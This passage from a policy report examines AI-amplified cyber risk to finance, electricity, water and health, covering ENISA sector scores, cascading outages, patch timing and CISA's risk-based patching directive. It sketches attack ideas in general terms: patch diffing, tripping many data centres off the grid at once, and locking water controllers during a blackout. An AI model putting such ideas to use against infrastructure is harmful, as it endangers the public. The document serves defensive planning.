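A register could avoid most of these problems by keeping the familiar scenarios and scoring each one twice, once with the AI tools attackers commonly use now and once with the strongest freely available models. The difference between the two scores would show how much AI adds to the risk, and large differences across many scenarios would show that AI is a common cause. Incidents without a human attacker would still need their own entries.

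In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were studying how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle. The government is also considering how organisations could report near misses. Airlines have long used such reports to learn about dangers before they cause a crash. A count of near misses involving AI agents would help analysts estimate the probability of a disaster before the first one happens, provided they also knew how many agents were in use and how often operators failed to report.

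## How finance, electricity, water and health differ in exposure and readiness

A bank and a village waterworks may face the same AI agent with very different defences. National risk registers do not measure this difference because they score events, such as an attack on a water company, rather than the readiness of a whole sector. ENISA's yearly comparison of sectors across the EU helps show which are poorly prepared, although it takes little account of AI.

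### How ENISA scores a sector

The third edition of *ENISA NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, May 2026) scores 22 sectors and subsectors on criticality and maturity. Criticality reflects how much a serious incident would harm society and the economy, how heavily the sector depends on computers, and how quickly people would feel the effects. Maturity reflects how well prepared the sector's companies, lawmakers and supervisors are. It has four parts: rules and guidance, risk management, information sharing, and operational preparedness, such as testing recovery plans.

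A sector is in the "risk zone" if its maturity is below the average for all sectors and its criticality is higher than its maturity. Road transport and shipping have similar maturity, for example, but only shipping is in the zone, because ENISA considers road transport less critical.

| Sector | Maturity in 2026 | In the risk zone? |
|---|---|---|
| Banking; electricity; telecommunications | High | No |
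| Aviation; financial market infrastructures (such as exchanges and clearing houses); trust services (such as electronic signatures) | High, up from moderate | No |
| Cloud; data centres; core internet services | Upper moderate | No |
| Gas | Moderate | Starting to leave |
| Health; rail; maritime; ICT service management (firms that run other organisations' IT) | Moderate | Yes |
| Space; public administration; drinking water | Low to moderate | Yes |
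| Waste water | Low | Yes |

Rail, drinking water and waste water entered the zone this year, partly because other sectors improved and raised the average, according to ENISA. They did not necessarily become less secure. Measuring sectors against the average makes it harder to judge the effect of AI, because if attackers improved faster than every sector, the sectors' relative positions would stay the same.

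None of the seven scoring dimensions is about AI. Skritaite and colleagues discuss it as part of the "emerging context", along with supply chains and geopolitics, and judge that attackers have so far benefited from it faster than defenders. ENISA raised rail's criticality partly because of its greater exposure to cyber threats, so the method could take account of AI in a similar way. Companies answered the survey between June and October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The next edition is due in 2027, according to ENISA's *Your Perspective Matters*.

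About 300 companies took part, an average of 14 per subsector, so a finding that 65% of a group do something might rest on nine firms. ENISA also uses answers from 100 national authorities and evidence from earlier years, and it adjusts the scores when companies' self-assessments differ from other evidence. The large gap between banking and water is therefore more reliable than a small year-to-year change. NIS2 mostly covers medium and large organisations, so the scores are a better guide to a city's water company than to a village's.

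### Finance

Banks use AI to spot fraud, assess loans and trade, and many now use it to look for flaws in their own software. Their main AI threat comes from the programs and suppliers they share. If a model finds a flaw in one that dozens of banks rely on, attackers could disrupt all of them at once, however well each bank protects its own network.

British authorities changed their tone quickly after the Mythos announcement. On 22 April 2026, an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks later, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned that frontier models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (Insurance Journal, 2026). They told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled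 defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks.

The Bank's governor was more measured in July. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) wrote that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. He added that the models could be expensive to use at scale and that developers restricted access to the strongest ones, but he warned that these limits might not last.

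The cost barrier already looks weak, because GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy were so cheap. BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, estimates that an attack using cheaper models can cost as little as $50 to $100. That is the price of one attempt, and a cheap model may well fail against a bank, but an attacker can afford to try many banks.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used three scenarios to explore how the contest between attackers and defenders might develop. In all three, firms may have many more flaws to assess and fix. Bailey thinks this could disrupt the financial system even without an attack, because hurried updates cause mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Banks therefore risk causing outages themselves if they cut testing short to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

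Reliance on a few AI suppliers adds two more problems. An outage at one supplier could affect many banks, and trading systems built on similar models might all sell at the same moment. The Bank is testing for the second problem, which it calls "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets financial regulators oversee important suppliers. In April, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of 2026. Bailey wrote in July that he expected the ministry to designate suppliers within days, but did not name them. He also noted that some suppliers too small to qualify may still serve several sectors.

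International work is at an earlier stage. In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, opened a consultation on twelve practices for using AI responsibly, one of which covers cyber risk. Anthropic has agreed to brief the board's members on weaknesses that Mythos found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). A G7 group of cyber experts, co-chaired by the US Treasury and the Bank of England, planned to speed up and expand its work on AI.

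Skritaite and colleagues partly credit DORA, an EU financial resilience law that has applied since January 2025, for the progress of the EU's exchanges and clearing houses. The law has also strengthened supervisors, but it predates Mythos-class models. BIS mentions reports that some central banks have since asked banks about their exposure to the new models.

Britain's largest unfinished task is to decide how quickly a bank must be able to recover. The Bank of England is considering whether firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines in an isolated environment, or switch to a stand-in service that meets customers' minimum needs. It also plans a consultation on cyber risk management, according to UK Finance (2026), a trade association.

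### Electricity

Grid companies can use AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Under President Biden's 2023 order, the US Department of Energy asked about AI's uses for the grid. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, the reply from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, is mainly about potential benefits.

By 2026, NERC's most urgent AI-related warning was about data centres as electricity customers. A data centre protects its computers by switching to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips. If several large data centres do this at once, power stations suddenly produce more electricity than customers are using, and the grid's frequency rises. Unless power stations cut their output quickly, safety equipment may start disconnecting them. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports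 events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, disappeared within seconds. In a draft of its warning, NERC (2026) wrote that planning studies had not predicted the sudden losses of load it had analysed since 2022.

NERC issued the final version, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), on 4 May. It is a Level 3 alert, the highest level, and only the third in NERC's history, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. It lists seven actions for grid companies. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that these actions are not mandatory and that NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring them. However, companies did have to answer 33 questions about the actions by August.

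Binding rules are still missing. In March 2026, a NERC working group proposed ways to close gaps in the reliability standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). E&E News reports that data centres, unlike power plants, do not have to tell grid monitors when they connect or disconnect.

An attacker might be able to exploit the same weakness by breaking into the power controls of several data centres and disconnecting them all at once, without attacking a power station. NERC's actions address the rapid growth of data centres rather than this kind of attack, but better models and monitoring would help with both.

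In ENISA's comparison, European electricity companies are among the organisations best prepared for more familiar attacks. Of those surveyed, 65% regularly test their incident response and business continuity plans, and the sector has its own EU cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows. Smaller sites can still have weak security despite the sector's high score. Skritaite and colleagues describe how attackers got into 30 wind and solar farms in Poland in December 2025 through internet-facing devices and weak login details. They installed destructive malware, damaged control equipment and disrupted communication with grid companies, although the farms kept generating.

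American energy companies have a similar problem with exposed equipment, as the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers showed. Such equipment is difficult to test because a careless test can interrupt the supply. This may partly explain why 65% of the European energy companies in ENISA's survey assess their security only ad hoc.

### Water

Water utilities can use AI to analyse sensor readings and detect intruders. WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre, publishes the *National Security Information Sharing Bulletin* (2026) with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The bulletin's main article covers these uses and the growing threat from attackers who use AI. EPA (2024) had already included a section on AI risks in its cybersecurity guidance.

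In June 2026 the EPA warned that AI companies were using public records requests to seek operating data from utilities. It said one company had asked for all of a utility's 2026 logs from its control software. An intruder could use such logs from many utilities to learn what normal operation looks like and how to avoid standing out.

The most immediate danger is simpler attacks on water controllers that anyone can reach over the internet. In July 2026, attackers changed passwords on such controllers to lock out the operators, as CISA (2026) warned on 30 July. The same day, the FBI and EPA announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, some of which degraded water operations. CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems that month, most often controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities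 Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that the effects included boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation. Some reports point to an Iranian group, but the attribution is uncertain.

These attacks did not require advanced AI. They matter for AI planning because they show how little skill an attacker needs to disrupt a waterworks. An AI agent could easily repeat them at thousands of exposed controllers.

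Most US water systems are small. The country has nearly 144,000 public water systems, including nearly 49,500 community systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 45,000 systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many of these have no money or staff for cybersecurity. Kramer and colleagues also cite an estimate that 80% of US water systems lack even basic security.

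The EPA has limited power to change this. It can make larger systems assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and it can step in during an emergency. In 2023 it tried to use existing rules to demand better cybersecurity, but withdrew the attempt after industry opposition and legal challenges. According to GAO, the EPA has itself identified significant limits in its authority. Legis1 reports that more than 70% of the systems the EPA has inspected since September 2023 violated basic assessment requirements.

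Large systems also have serious weaknesses. Legis1 reports that 97 systems with critical or high-risk flaws together serve about 26.6 million people, an average of some 274,000 each. It would take more than 8,000 systems serving 3,300 people each to reach that total. If the EPA wants to protect the most people with a small budget, it should start with the 97. But AI agents make it cheaper to attack thousands of small utilities, and the cost of protecting them has not fallen to match.

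Current help for water systems is small compared with the problem. The EPA identified weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 (EPA, 2026). It also announced $11.75 million in grants for ten projects, but the grants are only for midsize and large systems and cover extreme weather as well as cyberattacks. The federal government and Texas have started a pilot in which security companies look for weaknesses at no cost to utilities. Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System* reports that the volunteer programme DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association launched a Water Watch Center in August.

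Two senators have proposed much more, with security standards that vary by tier and $600 million a year in funding. Split equally among about 50,000 community water systems, that would be $12,000 each, which would not pay for one security specialist. Small utilities would gain more from a shared service that finds exposed controllers, disconnects them safely and monitors many networks at once.

European utilities have similar difficulties with old equipment, tight budgets and a lack of skilled staff. Skritaite and colleagues found that both drinking water and wastewater companies mostly react to attacks instead of preparing for them. No EU-wide forum deals specifically with the cybersecurity of either sector.

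### Health

Hospitals use AI to help with diagnosis, and some use robots in surgery. These systems add to the equipment a hospital must protect, but the more urgent threat is that AI makes ransomware attacks cheaper and faster. A hospital that cannot see its patients' records is under great pressure to pay the ransom.

Cyberattacks on health services can cause severe harm even without AI. In January 2026, an attack on two Belgian hospitals led to cancelled operations and patient transfers. In 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. Britain's National Health Service later listed the resulting delays among the factors that contributed to a patient's death. The Synnovis attack also shows that a hospital with good defences can lose an essential service when a supplier is attacked.

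ENISA's "moderate" score for the health sector probably overstates how ready hospitals are. Drug manufacturers' stronger performance helped to raise the score, while hospitals and other care providers struggle more. These providers often cannot track all their equipment or fix its flaws, and they blame small budgets and a shortage of skilled staff. For example, a scanner may run an operating system that its maker no longer supports. The hospital can isolate the scanner, but may then lose the connection that sends images to doctors.

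The EU adopted an action plan for hospital cybersecurity in January 2025. Skritaite and colleagues credit it with producing more guidance, and most of the health organisations they surveyed had used guidance to change their policies or controls. But national authorities often lack staff who understand both healthcare and cybersecurity.

In the same month, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed stronger security rules for health data. Hospitals would have to patch critical flaws within 15 days of a patch becoming available, divide their networks, and be able to restore important systems within 72 hours. The 15-day limit already looks slow for internet-facing systems, which the British NCSC now asks organisations to patch within hours. But many hospitals would find even 15 days hard to meet without more money and staff.

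### How a blackout reaches a hospital

Attacks on hospitals rarely spread to other sectors, according to Skritaite and colleagues, but failures elsewhere can easily spread to hospitals. Suppose, for example, that an AI-assisted attack on a grid company cuts power to a region for three days. A hospital there has a generator and 72 hours of fuel, so in theory it can cope.

| Hours after the blackout | What fails | What follows |
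|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grid power | The hospital, waterworks and bank data centre switch to generators; many shops can take only cash |
| 6 | Batteries at mobile phone masts | Customers cannot receive bank login codes; the waterworks cannot phone its fuel supplier |
| 12 | The waterworks' generator, which has run out of fuel | Pumping stops, and the town uses the water left in its tank |
| 24 | The water tank | The hospital cannot run dialysis or sterilise instruments, and starts moving patients |

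The hospital can keep working only until its first essential supply runs out. It has enough fuel for 72 hours, but the waterworks has enough for only 24, so the hospital's limit is 24 hours. Another 12 hours of fuel at the waterworks would raise that limit to 36 hours, while doubling the hospital's own fuel store would not change it. The cheapest way to protect the hospital may therefore be to spend money at a utility that neither the hospital nor its regulator controls.

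The disruption can also spread back to the power company. Many power stations need water for cooling, and engineers need working phones to coordinate a restart. The bank's data centre may also need water for cooling. Banking and electricity score highly with ENISA, yet both can depend on water, one of its lowest-scoring sectors.

A cloud failure can spread even faster. If the hospital's records and the bank's payment system run in the same cloud region, both may stop at once, and a backup generator would not restore either. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of websites and online services. Half of the cloud and data centre providers in ENISA's survey record risks without systematically ranking or addressing them.

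AI does not change how long the water in a tank lasts, but it could help an attacker hit several sectors at once, for example by locking a waterworks' controllers on the day of a blackout. Staff would have to run the pumps by hand while the phones were failing.

Agencies recognise these connections but have only partly modelled them. ENISA considers dependence between sectors when it scores criticality, but a single score cannot show which service fails first or which backup runs out. Bailey wrote that the Bank of England's cyber stress tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms and across shared suppliers. He also acknowledged that finance depends on energy and telecoms, whose security other authorities oversee. The US sector assessments of 2024 included almost no likelihoods that DHS could combine across sectors. None of these assessments, as published, follows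 an AI-assisted attack from a power company through the phone network and the waterworks to a hospital.

A first version could use a simple survey instead of a sophisticated model. Each hospital, bank and utility would tell a central team how many hours it can operate without power, phones, water or its cloud provider, and the team would look for places where one short backup undermines several longer ones. The answers would be just as useful to an attacker, so the team would have to keep the details secret and give each operator only the part that concerns it.

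## How faster discovery of software flaws changes patching

Patching is meant to stop attacks from succeeding, while backup power and stored water limit the damage when one does. AI is making patching harder. It makes flaws easier to find, so software makers publish more patches. It also makes a published patch easier to turn into an attack, so operators have less time to install each one.

### From patch to attack

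A patch reveals where a flaw was. Suppose a software maker adds a line of code that rejects any message longer than 256 characters. An attacker who compares the new version with the old one can guess that longer messages made the old version misbehave, and try them on machines that still run it. This analysis could take a skilled person days or weeks. An AI model can compare the versions, suggest what the change was for and test its guesses, so the attacker needs less skill and time.

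Google's threat researchers found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which flaws are discovered and exploited (Greig, 2026). They counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, a yearly rate of about 210, which is two-thirds more than the 127 exploited in 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to fast attacks on serious flaws, not to a surge in flaws that only attackers knew about. They also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to analyse patches, and suggest, less firmly, that attackers may find this easier than using AI to look for new flaws.

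Software makers are also getting less time to prepare a patch in secret. Anthropic, which uses its strongest models to search for flaws in widely used software, normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw it has reported. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 it will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. For software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, it will instead agree a timetable with the maker. But it will normally publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. A plant that patches its controllers twice a year could still be running the flawed version five months after those details are published.

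### ENISA's structural challenges

In July 2026, ENISA published a paper on what this means for European organisations, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*. ENISA (2026) announces seven "structural challenges" but lists eight:

- Organisations approve patches too slowly to keep up with automated attacks.
- Finding flaws has become so cheap that reports arrive faster than anyone can fix them.
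- Legacy systems have a backlog of flaws, and AI can help attackers find more.
- Technical staff have to check more reports, and also patches that AI has written.
- Attackers can use published patches to build exploits.
- Makers need to prevent flaws during development instead of relying on later patches.
- AI-written reports are overwhelming some open-source projects.
- Attackers can get in through a trusted supplier's software update and so bypass the outer defences.

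In many large organisations, a committee reviews each change to important systems before staff make it. The committee may meet once a week, but ENISA thinks defenders could have only minutes to act. ENISA calls this problem the "Authority Gap". It suggests operators may therefore have to let software install patches without waiting for approval, and weigh the risk of a faulty update against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach".

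Attackers use only a small share of flaws, so "near-certainty" is far too strong for most of them. The term is more reasonable for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting on a device anyone can reach. A committee could approve rules for such cases before an emergency, so that people still make the decision. For example, it could decide that staff should immediately install any patch for an actively exploited flaw in the remote-login gateway, provided they can undo it.

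The burden of checking is harder to reduce. For each report, someone has to reproduce the flaw, confirm it is new, judge its severity, and test that the repair does not create another flaw. One unnamed company told ENISA that it went from about 80 numbered flaws in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools. This case is probably extreme, and ENISA does not say how many of the flaws were serious.

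In January 2026, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, shut down its vulnerability disclosure programme because its maintainers could not cope with the number of poor reports. ENISA has since heard from industry that AI-written reports are much better. This may not reduce maintainers' work, because they have to fix real flaws rather than just discard false reports. ENISA also warns that attackers can combine several low-risk flaws into a serious attack, which makes it harder to decide which flaws to ignore.

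Many of ENISA's most alarming figures come from the security industry. It cites a trade news story about industry research for its claims that attackers can exploit a new flaw within 15 minutes of disclosure and that the median time from break-in to data theft is 72 minutes. For its warning that exploits may appear before patches, it cites a blog post by the security firm Suzu Labs. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security monitoring, is the source for the claim that in 75% of breaches the victim had logs that should have revealed the intruder. Where ENISA estimates that open-weight models will catch up in 9 to 12 months, it cites only a post by AISLE, another security firm.

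These companies investigate real attacks and may well be right, but they also sell defences against such attacks, and their clients may not be typical organisations. The 15-minute figure describes how quickly attackers can act rather than how long they usually take, so it is a sensible worst case for an internet-facing login page but a poor guide to the average flaw.

### Why operators hesitate

Suppose a utility installs patches every 30 days. A software maker releases a patch at the start of that period, and an exploit appears on day 1. If the utility waits until day 30 to install the patch, attackers have 29 days to use the exploit. Installing it by day 3 would reduce that to two days at most.

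Suppose 2% of patches cause an outage. With 10 patches a month, the utility can expect one outage every five months. With 50 patches a month, it can expect one every month, and its chance of getting through a month without an outage falls from about 82% to about 36%.

The larger number of patches causes this increase, but installing them faster can make it worse if the utility skips its tests. Suppose that testing a patch and waiting for the monthly maintenance window reduces the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%. Rushing then adds 1.5 percentage points of outage risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the device:

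| Invented device | Daily chance of a break-in through the flaw | Risk avoided by patching 27 days sooner | Outage risk added by rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing login gateway | 0.1% | About 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Controller deep inside the plant | 0.001% | About 0.027% | 1.5% |

The utility should rush the gateway's patch if a break-in would be at least as bad as an outage. It should rush the controller's patch only if a break-in would do more than about 55 times as much harm as a failed update. That might be true of a controller that doses chlorine, but probably not of one that runs a ventilation fan.

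An office can often restore the old version after a failed update while staff wait or use another computer, but a controller that fails to restart may leave a pump off while a tank runs dry. Automatic patching software may not account for a tank that is already low or a second pump that is out for repair. If it updates the main and backup controllers together, a faulty patch can disable both. A safer procedure is to try the patch on a spare controller, then update the backup, and update the main one only after the backup has run normally for a while. This is slow, and many small utilities do not have a spare.

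ENISA accepts that operators of essential services have to work within such limits. It says that in the short term they will need other protection while there is no patch, faster ways to install patches, or both.

### CISA's June 2026 directive

Operators can also reduce the risk by installing fewer patches urgently. This is the idea behind Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued to federal agencies on 10 June 2026. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further reduce the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces the text of the directive, which bases each deadline on four variables:

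- Exposure: whether outsiders can reach the device over a public network such as the internet.
- Known exploitation: whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used.
- Automation: whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit the flaw.
- Technical impact: whether the attacker gains total or only partial control.

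These give 16 combinations. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, list the deadlines in calendar days:

| Exposed? | In the KEV catalogue? | Automatable? | Deadline if total control | Deadline if partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus forensic triage | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 days, plus forensic triage | 14 days |
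| Yes | No | Yes | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus forensic triage | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |

One entry is in doubt because Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives three days plus forensic triage, instead of 14 days, for a listed flaw that lets attackers take total control of an unexposed device but that they cannot exploit automatically.

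Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already compromised the device. A patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already exploited it. Restarting a computer to install a patch can also erase evidence from its memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that CISA's guidance therefore tells agencies to collect the evidence before they patch, and to produce a report within 72 hours.

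The deadline runs from when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency finds it on a device and records it, whichever happens first. The agency may then get more time if it takes the device off the internet, or less if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue.

The previous directive, from 2021, covered only flaws in the catalogue and gave agencies two weeks to fix newer ones and six months to fix older ones. The catalogue keeps the same criteria for inclusion, but being in it is now only one of the four variables. Agencies now also have deadlines for flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, and can leave the least urgent until the next major upgrade. Under the old directive, CISA required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

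The new directive binds civilian agencies in the federal executive branch. It does not cover national security systems, and it binds contractors only if their contracts require it. Cloud companies that want to keep their federal certification must follow matching rules from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them. Power companies and waterworks do not have to follow the directive, but AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" them to adopt its approach, and WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities.

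Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December, so there is no record of compliance yet. CISA has some evidence that the workload is manageable. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so was 43 days.

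AI could also make the directive more demanding without any change to its text. As AI agents improve, attackers will be able to exploit more flaws automatically. If an exposed device has an unlisted flaw that gives attackers total control, the deadline is 14 days when the exploit can't be automated and three when it can. FedRAMP already tells cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they cannot. The share of flaws that can safely wait may therefore shrink. CISA has to review the deadlines every year, but attackers' tools could change faster.

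A utility could adopt much of this system with little work. CISA publishes its answers for three of the variables for every numbered flaw, so the utility only has to find out which of its devices are exposed. But none of the four variables measures physical harm. A flaw that gives an attacker total control of a lobby display gets the same technical impact score as one that gives total control of a chlorine pump. The utility would need to add a fifth variable for potential harm to the plant and the people who depend on it.

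### Do 100,000 flaws amount to a crisis?

The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Both counts were well above a mid-year forecast of about 66,000, which APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) described as far above the original estimate.

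VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase, but recording practices also affect the total. According to the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of flaws, more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers. Epoch AI (2026) gives the example of Linux, which began numbering thousands of bug fixes after it gained that right in 2024. Some of the growth therefore comes from flaws that would not have been numbered before.

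Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, equal to about 1.4% of the flaws published in that time, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Flaws found with AI were exploited at a similar rate (14 of 1,061).

The number of exploited flaws can rise even as the percentage falls. A 1.9% rate throughout 2025 would have meant about 915 exploited flaws, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The percentage is also only a rough guide to the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because some flaws first exploited this year may date from earlier years, attackers may not yet have used the newest ones, and some attacks go unnoticed. The Zero Day Clock does not calculate this percentage, largely because flaws are now numbered more widely, which has raised the number published but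 not the number listed as exploited.

The figures from Anthropic's public ledger look worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to software maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

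This probably exaggerates the failure, since many of the reports were recent and the ledger may lag behind the repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is highly critical of Anthropic, yet it traced 442 published flaws to the company, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products. By 30 November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches among 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is better but still leaves a large backlog.

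People's time is the main limit. As of October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Outside reviewers have confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). At curl, however, 19 of the first 34 reports the lead maintainer assessed were not vulnerabilities, and six were minor. Anthropic now sends some maintainers unchecked findings on request, which shifts the checking from a well-funded company to people who may be volunteers.

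"Crisis" is a fair word for what those maintainers face, but for most operators the figures better support setting priorities. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and what an attack would do to the business. If 500 of the year's 100,000 flaws affected a utility's equipment, attackers would use about seven of them at a rate of 1.4%. The true number could be higher, because attackers prefer popular products they can reach from the internet, but it would still be far below 500.

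Setting priorities works only if the utility learns which seven matter before attackers reach it. An entry in CISA's catalogue means that someone has already exploited the flaw, perhaps at another utility. The approach is therefore weakest against an attacker who exploits a new flaw at many sites on the same day, which AI agents make easier. Operators also have to filter out false alarms. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a serious flaw becomes public, and that many supposed exploits contain no working code.

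### Equipment that cannot be patched

A patching deadline does not help if a controller's manufacturer has gone out of business and can no longer issue patches. ENISA says that AI-assisted searching for flaws does not automatically make legacy systems "undefendable". It recommends switching off unneeded functions, dividing networks, monitoring, and replacing old equipment in stages.

Taking a device off the internet usually brings the most benefit for the least money. If a controller is connected directly to a cellular modem, the utility can put it behind a login gateway that requires a second proof of identity, so that an internet scan finds only the gateway. Staff should patch the gateway quickly, because it becomes the main way in for attackers.

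Under CISA's deadlines, disconnecting a device from the internet does not always allow more time to patch it. For example, if a controller has a flaw that lets attackers automate an attack and gain total control, taking it off the internet extends the deadline from three days to 60, but only if the flaw is not in the KEV catalogue. If the flaw is listed, the deadline remains three days, presumably because an intruder elsewhere in the network could still exploit it.

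Isolating systems inside the plant deals with that danger. A firewall can let one engineering computer send commands to the controller and block every other machine. If managers only need to see readings, the plant can use a data diode, a device that lets information out but physically cannot carry commands in. Neither device stops an attack that arrives on a contractor's laptop or in a supplier's infected update, so the plant also has to check what staff and suppliers bring in. It also has to keep an offline copy of each controller's program so it can rebuild the system.

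Monitoring is easier in a plant than in most offices because controllers repeat the same tasks. If one computer reads the tank level from a controller every second, a command from a different computer to change the chlorine dose stands out. A sensor can copy the network traffic without sending anything to the controller, so it is unlikely to disturb an old device.

Manual operation is the last resort. It requires switches that work without the controller, written instructions, and enough staff who have practised. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations and someone must visit each one every four hours. If a crew can cover eight stations in that time, the utility needs two crews on duty around the clock, or six crews a day with eight-hour shifts. A utility with five employees could not keep this up for long, and might need an agreement to borrow staff from neighbouring utilities.

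These measures can protect a legacy controller for years, but engineers lose convenient remote access, someone has to maintain the firewall rules, and workers must spend time practising. Operators should include these burdens when they compare keeping an old controller with replacing it, because considering only the purchase price makes keeping it look cheaper than it is.

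## Guidance on putting AI into industrial control systems

Operators are adding AI to plants whose old controllers they still struggle to protect. A badly trained model can set a pump wrongly even when no attacker is involved, and firewalls and patches do little to prevent this. American, Australian and allied agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025 and on AI agents in May 2026.

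### What AI does in a plant

Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort an operator's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, uses these levels to describe where AI fits. Predictive models, which learn from past readings to estimate a quantity or spot something unusual, usually work at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, usually work in the business network, sometimes on data copied out of the plant.

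AI's main uses differ in how much time anyone has to catch a mistake. The table runs from the least dangerous use to the most dangerous:

| Use | If the model is wrong | What can stop the error doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | The company schedules too much or too little supply | Reserve capacity, and hours in which to correct the plan |
| Predicting equipment failure | Staff replace a good part, or a pump fails without warning | Routine inspections and backup pumps |
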